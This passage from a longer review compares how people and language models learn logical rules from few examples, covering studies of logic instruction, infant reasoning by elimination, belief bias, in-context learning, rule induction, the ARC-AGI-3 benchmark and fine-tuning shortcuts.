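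The students then attempted 44 problems, and did so again a week later. Twenty resembled the booklet's contents but used different sentences or symbols. The other 24 used forms that the booklet had not shown: Venn diagrams, logic gates like those in computer circuits, selection tasks, and questions about which of three statements is most probable. Most problems offered three answers, so guessing would get about a third right. The table gives the average scores, along with the average for ten people who took the test without a booklet.

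| What the booklet showed for each principle | Score at once | Score a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Two example sentences side by side | 62.2% | 64.6% |
| Symbols only, such as "p → q" | 58.5% | 61.2% |
| The same two sentences, one after the other | 55.2% | 57.9% |
| One example sentence beside the symbols | 54.3% | 53.8% |
| No booklet | 42.0% | |

Schalk and colleagues used the group that saw two sentences one after the other as their baseline. Only the students who saw the sentences side by side did reliably better, by about half a standard deviation. Their lead over the group that saw symbols alone was too small to be reliable. Comparing two cases directly probably helps because the learner has to look for what they share, which is the principle. The group that saw a sentence beside the symbols did surprisingly badly, given that many textbooks introduce rules this way. Schalk and colleagues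 suspect that these students only matched the letters to that one sentence.

Here a few examples taught people something that lasted a week. The side-by-side group studied ten truth tables and scored about 20 points higher than the no-booklet group, which studied none. That group was very small, though, and the best-taught students still missed more than a third of the problems. The scores also pool all 44 problems, so they don't show how much people improved on the selection tasks.

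### Logic or a matching rule

A higher score after teaching can also come from a statistical shortcut. Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, tested for one such shortcut: accepting any argument whose second premise and conclusion repeat the two halves of its "if" statement. For example, given the premise "if John is hungry, then he has eaten too little", a person using this shortcut would correctly accept "John is hungry, so he has eaten too little" (modus ponens). They would also accept "John has eaten too little, so he is hungry", which is invalid because it affirms the consequent.

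The psychologists also wrote non-matching versions that ended in the opposite conclusion, such as "so John is full" in the second argument. They could then measure how much more often people accepted the matching versions. Logic justifies a large gap for the valid form but none for the invalid form.

In their second experiment, 130 students judged 32 such arguments, studied a short lesson on why one form is valid and the other isn't, and then judged 32 more. The lesson ended with a 12-item test, and students who scored below 90% repeated the lesson, for at most three rounds in total. Before the lesson, the gap was 97 percentage points for the valid form and 93 for the invalid one, so the students' judgements looked almost exactly like matching. Afterwards, the gap was 99 points for the valid form and 21 for the invalid one. A few minutes of explanation and at most 36 practice items had largely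 corrected a very common fallacy.

The lesson gave the students a rule to apply when someone asked for logic, but it did not reliably change their unprompted reactions. On half of the trials, they were told to ignore logic and judge whether the conclusion was believable. The match between the pieces still swayed these judgements, and the lesson made no reliable difference to this effect.

The second experiment is also limited because it tested only the forms it had taught, with new words, so it measured transfer to new content but not to new forms. The first experiment, with 202 students, taught four forms without their non-matching versions, and judgements of the untaught versions barely changed. The other two inferences were also much harder to teach. On the first experiment's training test, students scored 90% on modus ponens, 72% on modus tollens, and 54% and 52% on the two fallacies,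 where guessing would score 50%. Even with repeated lessons on only two forms, 32 of the 130 students in the second experiment never reached 90%.

Ghasemi and colleagues think such short lessons prompt people to use logical knowledge they already have, rather than giving them new knowledge. If they are right, people learn so quickly in large part because of what they already knew.

### Reasoning by elimination in infants and young children

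Some of the logical ability people have before they see the examples may develop very early in life. If a toy is in one of two boxes and it isn't in the first, it is in the second. This inference is called the disjunctive syllogism (A or B; not A; therefore B), and researchers have looked for it in children who cannot yet talk.

In *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (2018), Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues showed films to 12- and 19-month-olds. A doll and an umbrella with identical tops come on stage. A screen hides them, and a cup scoops up one of them so that only its top shows. The screen then drops to reveal the umbrella, so the cup must hold the doll. Finally the umbrella leaves, and the cup turns out to hold either the doll or, impossibly, another umbrella.

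Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. The 19-month-olds looked at the impossible ending for 10.5 seconds on average and at the possible one for 7.7, while the 12-month-olds looked for 7.6 and 6.2 seconds. They might have been reacting only to seeing the same object twice in a row, so the researchers made films in which the possible ending repeated an object and the impossible one did not. Both age groups still looked longer at the impossible ending. Their pupils also widened more at the moment when they could make a deduction than in films where they had already seen which object went into the cup.

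An infant could behave this way without any idea of "or". *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* describes Leahy and Carey's account, in which infants and animals imagine a single possibility and treat it as fact. An infant who guessed that the cup held the umbrella would then see the umbrella elsewhere and guess again. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues consider a similar explanation, in which the mind tries the most likely alternative first and moves to the next when it fails. They answer that this still requires the infant to represent the alternatives, and that a logical inference is the simpler explanation. In Leahy and Carey's account, the infant doesn't represent them, so this answer doesn't rule out their account. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues also allow that the ability may rest on a system for keeping track of objects.

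*Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* reports that infants who had worked out by elimination which object was hidden used that knowledge to learn which object a person preferred. This makes it less likely that the inference is only part of object tracking, but it does not show whether infants hold two possibilities in mind or revise one guess.

Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey designed a harder test in 2016 to separate those two explanations. A child sees two pairs of cups. The experimenter hides a sticker in one cup of each pair and then shows that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must hold a sticker, while each cup in the second pair has a 50% chance of holding one. A child who is only guessing where the stickers are has no reason to prefer the certain cup. According to *Language facilitates 2.5-year-olds reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism*, children aged three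 to five chose the certain cup and two-and-a-half-year-olds did not.

Even the older children might have succeeded by avoiding the empty cup and staying with the pair that the experimenter had just touched. A later experiment with 100 children blocked that strategy by visibly taking a sticker out of one cup, so that the other cup in that pair had to be empty and the better choice was in the other pair. Only five-year-olds did better than chance on both versions. Children succeed at younger ages on other tasks. Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed with the cups when told which one is empty. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, found that 36 toddlers aged 2.3 to 3.2 years reasoned by elimination when they learned new words, learned facts about a person and worked out who had won a race.

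There is therefore good evidence that children reason by elimination before any schooling, but much weaker evidence that one-year-olds have a concept of "or". This evidence doesn't settle whether the ability is inborn or comes from early experience. It is directly relevant to the Sudoku experiment because the hidden single is the same kind of elimination, with nine cells instead of two boxes. The adults in that experiment had used this inference since early childhood, and the tutorial showed them where to apply it.

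### Why nobody can learn the most basic rules by being told them

There is also an argument, going back to Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, that some logic has to come before instruction. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant one more premise, that if the first two statements are true, then the conclusion is true. The Tortoise grants this and still won't draw the conclusion. Achilles adds a premise about those three premises, and so on without end. A reasoner has to apply a rule of inference, and accepting the rule as another premise doesn't make anyone apply it.

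In lectures in the 1970s, the philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into a problem about learning, which Romina Padró named the adoption problem in a 2015 dissertation, *What the Tortoise Said to Kripke*. The problem concerns someone who never draws conclusions about particular cases from general statements. Told that all ravens are black and that the bird outside is a raven, this person concludes nothing about the bird. A teacher tries to help by stating the missing rule, that whatever holds of all things of a kind holds of each one. But that rule is itself a general statement, and using it means applying it to a particular case, the statement about ravens. The person lacks this ability, so hearing the rule doesn't help. Modus ponens raises the same difficulty, because the rule is itself an "if" statement ("if you accept an 'if' statement and its first half, accept its second half").

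The problem affects only the most basic rules. A person who can apply general and conditional statements could learn the disjunctive syllogism, or the rules of an unfamiliar logic, from a textbook.

One reply is that people acquire many abilities, such as riding a bicycle, without being told a rule. A child might likewise come to reason from "all" to "this one" through imitation, drill or maturation. Padró's argument allows for this, since it concerns only abilities gained by accepting a principle. Another reply is that a person who draws no conclusions about this raven from "all ravens are black" has perhaps not understood the word "all", and so has not accepted the statement. In that case the learner needs to learn a word, and the argument shows that definitions alone can't teach it. On either reply, a teacher who explains a rule relies on an ability that the explanation didn't supply.

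An example isn't a statement of a rule, so whether the problem applies to learning from examples depends on how the learning works. Some learners use the examples to form a general hypothesis, such as "arguments of this form are valid", and then apply it to the next item. To do that, they must already be able to reason from the general to the particular. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a broader version of this point against the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought logic came at the end of a long development reaching into adolescence. As Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues recount, Fodor replied that if learning means testing hypotheses, a learner must already have the concepts needed to formulate them, including logical concepts.

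A learner can also change its habits a little with each example, without formulating anything. Training a neural network works this way, which avoids the regress because the network doesn't have to infer anything from a rule. The argument doesn't establish how many examples this takes, but it does explain why a person who grasps a rule from one example is at a different stage from a network that starts from nothing. The person is applying basic inferences to a new subject, while the network also has to acquire those inferences.

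### Belief bias in people and in models

Even adults with years of experience and schooling reason unevenly. For example, the argument "All flowers fade, and all roses fade, so all roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. The same reasoning would show that all curtains are flowers, since curtains fade too. People tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, which is known as belief bias. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, when conclusions were believable, 92% of answers were correct for valid arguments but only 8% for invalid ones.

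Macchi and colleagues gave the argument about roses to students in Milan. Some had never studied logic, and others had just taken the final exam of a 64-hour logic course. The wording of the questions varied between groups.

| Question | Correct without logic training | Correct after the course |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 4% | 10% |
| Can you infer it, following the criteria of logic? | 41% | 67% |
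| Does it necessarily follow? | 66% | 77% |

The course made no significant difference to the answers to the plain question, even on the day of the examination. Adding the word "necessarily" raised the untrained students' score by 62 points. Macchi and colleagues conclude that people can already tell what follows from what, and that they take the plain question as an everyday one about whether the conclusion is true. On this view, people owe little of their logical ability to the course. The new wording may also have made students more willing to answer "no" to any question. Macchi and colleagues raise that objection to an earlier study, in which longer instructions lowered the acceptance of valid arguments too, but they tested their own new questions only on the invalid argument.

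People's knowledge of a subject also affects how well they reason about it. For example, if two whole numbers are both even, their sum is even, but an even sum doesn't show that both numbers are even, since 3 and 5 also have an even sum. Braithwaite and Rafferty, in *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content*, found that people who were better at producing and sorting such examples reasoned better with "if" in algebra, after allowing for their general algebra knowledge and their everyday reasoning. Training people on the examples improved their reasoning. They conclude that deduction in mathematics is partly a skill specific to mathematics, which fits poorly with the idea of a single logical ability that people acquire once and then use everywhere.

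Language models have shown a similar unevenness. Dasgupta and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, on syllogisms they had written themselves so that none would have appeared in its training text. With no examples in the prompt, it strongly tended to call arguments valid when the conclusion fitted ordinary beliefs and invalid when it didn't. It also tended to call arguments in nonsense words valid. The published version of this work, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, compared several models with people on syllogisms and the selection task and found similar accuracy and effects of content.

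Eisape and colleagues compared people with PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023, on syllogisms whose terms had no obvious connection, which removes most of the influence of prior beliefs. On the 27 pairs of premises from which a conclusion follows, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. The pairs the models got wrong were also hard for people. On the 37 pairs from which nothing follows, the models almost never gave that answer, so they scored close to zero. People are also reluctant to give it, but much less so, which means the models reasoned better than people only on the first 27 pairs.

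Newer models can largely avoid belief bias when they reason at length. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) tested Qwen and Gemma models. Asked for an immediate answer, the models judged syllogisms more accurately when belief and logic agreed. When they worked step by step, this difference shrank almost to nothing in the best case. However, *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) still found significant belief bias in most of the models it tested. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a 2026 research competition on the bias. The competition's scoring formula divided a system's accuracy by a number that grew with the influence of content on its answers.

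Similar mistakes don't prove that people and models reason in the same way. A model trained on human writing may reproduce the errors in that writing, as Eisape and colleagues suggest. But the similarity makes it hard to use these mistakes as evidence that a model has learned something other than logic, because the same argument would apply to most of the students in Milan.

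## Learning from examples given in the prompt

People who reason badly about syllogisms can study solved ones, and the nearest equivalent for a language model is a prompt that begins with solved problems. For example, a user might write four arguments, each followed by "valid" or "invalid", and then a fifth with no label. The model continues the text, and because a label followed each of the first four arguments, the most likely continuation is a label for the fifth. Models have often answered more accurately with such examples than without them.

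The improvement has two possible explanations. The model may work out a rule from the solved problems and apply it to the new one, as the Sudoku solvers did. Or it may have learned to judge arguments during pretraining, in which case the examples only help it identify the task and the form of answer the user wants. Putting wrong answers in the examples can tell these explanations apart, because they should prevent the model from learning a rule but do little harm if the examples only identify the task.

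### Examples with wrong answers

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the solved examples in a prompt need correct answers. They used six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, and 26 datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, spotting hate speech and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt contained 16 solved examples, with either correct answers or answers picked at random from the possible ones.

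Models generally scored higher when the prompt included correct examples than when it included none. Giving the examples random answers instead lowered scores by at most 5 points for nearly every model, and by an average of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. When all the example answers were wrong, models kept at least 92% of the improvement from correct examples in three of the four cases the researchers examined. Using more than eight examples added little, whether or not the answers were correct.

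Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example sentences with unrelated text usually reduced scores by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the answers with random English words reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the answer itself. So the models used the examples to learn the kind of text to expect, the possible answers and the layout, but hardly used them to learn which answer went with which sentence.

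This is good evidence that the examples identified a task, but only for tasks of a familiar kind. A model trained on a large part of the web has seen many angry and happy reviews. Testing whether examples can teach a rule requires a task that the model cannot already do.

### Proofs in invented worlds

Using made-up words is one way to keep a model from recalling the answer. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, generated puzzles such as "Every wumpus is a yumpus. Every yumpus is a zumpus. No yumpus is red. Fae is a wumpus. True or false: Fae is not red?" The proof has two steps, from wumpus to yumpus and from yumpus to not red. Each prompt had eight such questions with complete proofs, followed by a new question. Proofs took one, three or five steps, and a program checked the model's answer and every step it wrote.

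Only the largest GPT-3 model tested did better than chance. It did well on proofs of one and three steps, but on five-step proofs it fell to chance when the premises were given in the reverse of the order in which the proof needed them. Most of its individual steps were valid, including 93.2% of those in the five-step proofs about invented worlds. Its typical mistake was to take a valid step that didn't help prove the conclusion, such as inferring that Fae is a zumpus, after which it often failed to return to the correct proof.

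The model did much better when the puzzles stated true facts about real animals. Five-step puzzles were then no harder than three-step ones, because the model could use prior knowledge to skip steps. With false statements about real animals, such as "all mammals are cats", it did slightly worse than with invented animals. Prior knowledge therefore accounted for some of its apparent skill, but its results with invented animals show that it could also apply a form of argument to new content.

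The eight examples always used the same rule and the same number of steps as the question, so this experiment can't show whether they taught the rule or prompted the model to recall it. Saparov and other colleagues addressed this in 2023, in *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models Using OOD Examples*, by varying which deduction rules the examples contained. The four models they tested could combine rules in ways the examples had not shown, but struggled with proofs longer than those in the examples. They also needed to see an example before they could produce proofs by cases or by contradiction, which involve temporarily assuming something and seeing what follows. For these two forms, the examples did more than identify the task, though both had presumably appeared in the models' pretraining data.

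### What later models changed

Worked examples later became much less useful on familiar tasks. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), researchers at Renmin University of China and Huawei tested models such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on mathematics. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not improve results over telling the model to reason step by step, even when a stronger model had written the examples. The models mostly ignored the examples and followed the instruction. This would make sense if the examples had mainly served to show models that they should reason in steps, since newer models do so when told to.

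Models have more to learn from examples when the problems are unfamiliar and difficult. *EvaLearn* (2025) tested nine models from early 2025 on sequences of seven related problems. Of these sequences, 102 were on logic, such as a set of sliding-tile puzzles. Before each new problem, the model saw the earlier problems, its own answers and a grader's comments on those answers. On the logic problems, five models did better with this help and four did worse. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 45.8% to 59.9%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 41.7% to 29.6%. Both models reason at length before they answer, so that ability alone did not determine whether a model benefited.

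People and language models also differ in what they do with the information. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, taught 72 participants an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill. Participants saw only statements comparing neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", and learned from feedback which were true. The test then covered every pair in both directions, so participants had to reverse what they had learned ("Einstein is worse than Lincoln") and combine several facts.

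Three open models received the same statements and answers in their prompts. They passed 90% accuracy on these statements within two rounds, while people needed about ten. But on the test, the 54 people who had learned the statements scored higher overall than the models. These people averaged 90% when the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley and 86% when it put Presley above Einstein, a difference that could be due to chance. The less plausible ranking clearly lowered the models' accuracy on longer inferences.

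More than half of these 54 people reported keeping the whole ranking in mind while learning, though nobody had told them to. Those who relied on a ranking were more accurate and faster at test. When the researchers put the ranking in the prompt as a single ordered line, Llama 3.1 70B answered almost perfectly. The model could reason from a good summary of its examples but did not produce one unprompted.

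### Which objects are wudsy?

A prompted model starts with everything it learned in pretraining, as an adult starts with everything learned in life, so prompting is arguably the fairest way to compare the two. The most detailed comparison on logical rules is Loo, Pavlick and Feiman's *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Brown University, *Journal of Memory and Language*, 2026). It uses the same 112 concepts and human answers as Ellis.

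Learners again mark which figures in each of 25 small sets belong to a concept with a made-up name, such as "wudsy", then see the right answers before the next set. In 34 of the 112 rules, whether a figure is wudsy depends only on its own size, colour and shape, as in "blue or small". These are propositional rules, which can be stated with "and", "or" and "not". The other 78 depend on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object" or "the same colour as a triangle". These need the quantifiers "all" or "there exists", so they belong to first-order logic.

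The researchers described the figures in words ("medium blue rectangle") and put all the earlier sets, with their correct labels, in the prompt. They tested ten models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and compared them mainly with a Bayesian program that Steven Piantadosi and colleagues designed in 2016 to model human learning on this task. The program has the logical operations built in, combines them into candidate rules, and weighs each rule by its simplicity and fit to the labels, much as in the Number Game. The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the figures, when a learner has already seen most of the evidence.

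| Learner | Propositional rules | Rules that need quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian program | 99.4% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 95.3% | 75.4% |
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-2 | 70.3% | 70.9% |

On propositional rules, the best models did slightly better than the average person. On the other rules, Gemma, a small open model from Google, was about level with people, and GPT-4 was below them. GPT-4 scored less than three points higher on these rules than GPT-2, a 2019 model that could read only the first 14 sets, so a model could probably get much of GPT-4's score without grasping the rule. People's scores also varied widely. A randomly chosen participant would land in the bottom quarter of human scores on about 18% of the rules, and GPT-4 did so on 17%.

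A learner can label figures correctly without finding the rule. In the second experiment, Loo and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write down its rule before it labelled each set, and converted the rules into code to check them. On propositional rules, 96.3% of its labels matched the rule it had just written. Its final rule was equivalent to the true one in 15 of 34 cases, compared with 28 for the Bayesian program.

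GPT-4's rules tended to be long lists of features. For "circle or blue" it wrote "blue or (yellow or green circle)", which is clumsy but correct. For "blue or small" it wrote "small (triangle or rectangle)", which fitted only 70% of the labels. It never found any of the three rules that require exactly one of two conditions to hold. For the rules that need quantifiers, it found no correct rules in the sample the researchers checked. Instead it listed features of figures that had been labelled wudsy so far. For "one of the smallest", its list of sizes and shapes fitted 35% of the labels.

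It is unclear whether people find the short rule while the model finds only an approximation, because when Piantadosi's team asked their participants for their rules, the descriptions were too vague to use. The participants may, like the model, have built up long lists, which would explain why they too found the quantifier rules hard.

The third experiment compared learning step by step, matching the share of people who called each figure wudsy with the probability that a model gave to that answer. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma on people's answers, adjusting about 2% of its weights, because the Bayesian program's designers had also fitted their program to human answers. They then tested both on sequences of figures not used to fit either one. The tuned Gemma accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, more than the Bayesian program did.

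The learning curves show where this agreement comes from. People's accuracy drops suddenly when a figure contradicts the rule that seemed best until then, and the tuned model's accuracy often dropped at the same figures. When the model learned a rule, it usually made the same kinds of mistakes as people along the way, while the Bayesian program often learned rules in a way that people did not. There were exceptions, such as the rule "same colour as another object", which people and the Bayesian program learned while the tuned model stayed at about the level of guessing.

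Tuning Gemma on the correct answers instead made it more accurate, at 92.7%, but it then explained only 57.6% of the variation in human answers. The human-tuned model's similarity to people therefore did not come merely from getting the answers right. The experiment still provides little evidence about learning from few examples, because that model had been trained on human answers for all 112 rules before the test.

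The fourth experiment tested whether tuning had only taught the model tricks specific to each rule. A model tuned without 20 of the rules matched people on those 20 about as well as a model tuned on all of them, but the 20 rules used the same components as the others. When the rule was "has the majority colour", a concept absent from all 112 rules, tuning made almost no difference. Adding a rule about the minority colour to the tuning raised the share of human variation explained on the majority rule only from 0 to 22%. The researchers think tuning is more likely to have made existing concepts more prominent than to have taught new ones.

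Since "wudsy" has no prior meaning, the models could only have learned its meaning from the labels. This means they learned a rule rather than just recognising a task. The rule's form was new, but its parts, such as "blue", "circle" and "or", were familiar to both models and people, which explains why about 75 examples could be enough.

A third possibility combines the other two. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes a few rules in English and in code, and Bayesian updating weighs and revises them as examples arrive. One test covered 250 procedures for transforming lists of numbers, which people had learned from examples. With 5 proposals per step, the system predicted which procedures people would find hard far better than an earlier program that searched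 through 500,000. It also reproduced people's tendency to cling to first impressions. People who see 30, 31 and 33 tend to settle on "numbers around 30", and keep to it even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 suggest multiples of three. A language model on its own did not fit the human data as well. The researchers deliberately avoided models trained to reason at length, so the results do not show how those would do.

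Models that reason at length still make some of the same mistakes as people. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to the original puzzles of Chollet's ARC test, in which two to five pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden transformation. For each wrong answer, they searched for a small change to the correct program that would produce it, and succeeded for about half of the human errors. The altered programs were often simpler than the correct one. In about a fifth of these cases, the person's apparent rule fitted only some of the examples, often the first ones shown. The reasoning models also oversimplified and settled for partial rules, to an extent that depended on how much they reasoned.

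### Choosing the examples

In all of these experiments, someone else chose the examples, but in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), the learner chose them. Participants had four objects and a machine, and some of the objects, called nexioms, could turn the machine on. Any one nexiom was enough under an or-rule, while an and-rule required all of them to be on the machine together. Participants could test any combination as often as they liked before naming the nexioms and choosing between the two rules.

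With four objects and two rules, there are 32 possible explanations. A test with two outcomes can at best halve the list, so no strategy can always finish in fewer than five tests. Suppose two of the objects are nexioms. Under an or-rule, testing each object alone identifies the rule and the nexioms in four tests, because two of the objects turn the machine on. Under an and-rule, all four of those tests fail. A better plan in that case is to test all four objects together and then leave out one at a time. The machine stays off only when the missing object is a nexiom, so five tests are enough.

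The researchers assigned 102 adults to this version, half to each rule, and ran six language models on 24 trials per rule. The table shows how often each found both the right objects and the right rule.

| Learner | And-rule | Or-rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| People | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
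| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

And-rules were harder for everyone. Successful people needed 11.2 tests on average to find one, and GPT-5 needed 10.4, about twice the minimum. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models remained below the best people, whom they defined as a group of six per rule who made no errors. No model could have beaten that group on accuracy. GPT-5 clearly did better than the average participant, but the exact percentages are uncertain because its 24 trials per rule were six different problems with four attempts at each.

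Another 102 adults watched a recording of somebody else's tests. For and-rules, they named the right objects 45% of the time, while people who ran their own tests did so 69% of the time, even though both groups saw the same evidence. Examples can evidently help a learner more when the learner chose them. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests, and only 12% of them named the right objects, though the procedure may have confused them.

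### Written advice from a few problems

A model normally loses what it learned from examples in its prompt when the conversation ends. In *CORE*, Nasvytis, Han and colleagues (2026) developed a way to keep this learning without changing the model's weights, by storing short pieces of written advice. They were trying to explain why people can improve with a handful of practice problems, and cited Nam and McClelland's Sudoku experiment as evidence of such improvement.

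The method begins with a small set of problems whose answers a program can check. When the model fails one, it compares that attempt with a successful one at the same or a similar problem and writes advice based on what made the difference. It then retries the failed problem with one piece of advice in the prompt, and the system keeps the advice only if the retry succeeds. For each new problem, the system retrieves up to 25 pieces of advice that have helped on similar problems. One piece of advice for matchstick puzzles was that moving a stick to turn a minus sign into a second equals sign can make an equation with three equal parts.

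The researchers tested this on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, with 100 new problems per task. ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and owns which pet. MathGAP is a set of arithmetic word problems. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs.

| Task | No advice | Advice from 5 problems | From 10 | From 100 |
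|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 50.9% | 70.0% | 71.7% | 66.3% |
| Matchstick arithmetic | 68.1% | 87.3% | 90.7% | 87.0% |
| MathGAP | 47.2% | 87.3% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 17.9% | 40.0% | 42.3% | 42.7% |

The model learned about as much from five problems as from a hundred. In 9 of the 12 combinations of task and number of problems, the method also beat all four methods it was compared with, including reinforcement learning on an equally small budget. The examples gave the model very little information, since it learned only whether each attempt was right.

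The model practiced on about as many distinct problems as the Sudoku participants, but it practiced much more. The run with five problems took 2,050 attempts, or 410 per problem, although with ten problems most of the improvement came within the first 350 attempts. The new problems were of the same kinds as the practice ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether advice from logic grids would help with another kind of logic.

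The check on new advice is also weak. If the model already solves a problem half the time, useless advice will pass half the time. The system partly corrects for this in later attempts by recording how well each piece of advice works. The average improvement fell from 27 points to 23 without that record, to 23 when the model wrote advice only from failed attempts, and to 20 when it wrote advice only from successful ones. Schalk and colleagues likewise found that students learned logical principles best from two examples side by side.

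### Learning the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures how efficiently a learner works out an unfamiliar situation by acting in it. Each test is a simple visual game on a 64 × 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games and 110 that the organisers reserve for testing, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones into harder puzzles. The games involve deduction, because a player who has learned the rules must infer which moves will succeed, but they also test much else.

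The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people playing for the first time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets the baseline for each level at the "upper-median" number of actions among human testers, divides it by the player's count, and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%, so blind trial and error scores close to zero. A player who beats the baseline can score at most 115% on a level, and later levels count for more.

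People could solve all the games at launch, while the leading models scored under 1%. Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, against a previous record of 7.8%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one.

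In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on previous work. The size of the gap suggests that forgetting explains much of what looked like slow learning. As of 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The last figure is well above Fable's 79%, so the list probably includes results from adapted setups.

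These scores depend on large models and a lot of computing power. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an official score of 16.53 in the benchmark's public competition, where a system must run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours. The scoring also does not count how much a model thinks between actions. ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra cost $26,000 on the standard setup.

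Measured by number of actions alone, the best models now learn these games at least as efficiently as people. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize noted that the model wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Han and McClelland had found this kind of reorganising in people but had to supply it to Llama.

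## Fine-tuning on a small set of labelled examples

Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, stores what a model learns in its weights, so the model can use it without seeing the examples again. Researchers have usually tested fine-tuned models on new items from the same source as the training items. In logic, a high score on such a test can greatly overstate what the model has learned.

### How fine-tuning changes the weights

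Suppose a model has to label arguments "valid" or "invalid". For each training example, it computes a probability for each label. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.6, its loss, which measures how wrong it was, is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The training program works out whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Next time, the model might give the correct label a probability of 0.62, for a loss of 0.48. In practice, the program averages the loss over a batch of examples before each adjustment. The number of adjustments a task needs depends partly on the starting weights, and some researchers train models to be good starting points.

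Fine-tuning favours anything that makes the correct labels more probable, whether it is a logical rule or a shortcut that happens to predict the labels. If the test items come from the same source as the training items, the shortcut will work on them too.

In *LoNLI*, Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The training data was MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs, and BERT labelled 84.5% of new pairs from this collection correctly. They then tested it on pairs such as "John, but not Harry, is a doctor" and "Harry is a doctor", which contradict each other whatever the names and the profession. With men's names, BERT labelled 92% of pairs correctly when the profession was "professor", 80% when it was "doctor" and none when it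 was "engineer". A model that had learned what "but not" means would do equally well with all three.

Storing material in the weights can also take far more text than putting it in a prompt. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation, compared the two using questions about 265 articles and stories totalling 1.3 million tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 39.5% of the questions correctly without the texts, and 60.4% when a search program put relevant passages in the prompt. Training the model on the articles themselves lowered its score. Its score without the texts reached 56.2% only after it was trained on 455 million tokens of new text that GPT-4 had generated from the articles, 350 times the original amount. These questions tested facts about the articles, and a rule of logic is much shorter than 265 articles, so the comparison may not carry over to learning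 rules.

### Twenty examples per template

Tarunesh and colleagues also measured how many examples a model needs to learn simple inferences. They wrote 363 templates and filled in each one in 1,000 ways, which gave 363,000 sentence pairs. For example, one template pairs "John and Harry are apathetic" with "John is apathetic", which follows from it, and the names and adjectives vary from pair to pair. The templates cover 17 kinds of reasoning, including negation, quantifiers, comparison, time, space and counting.

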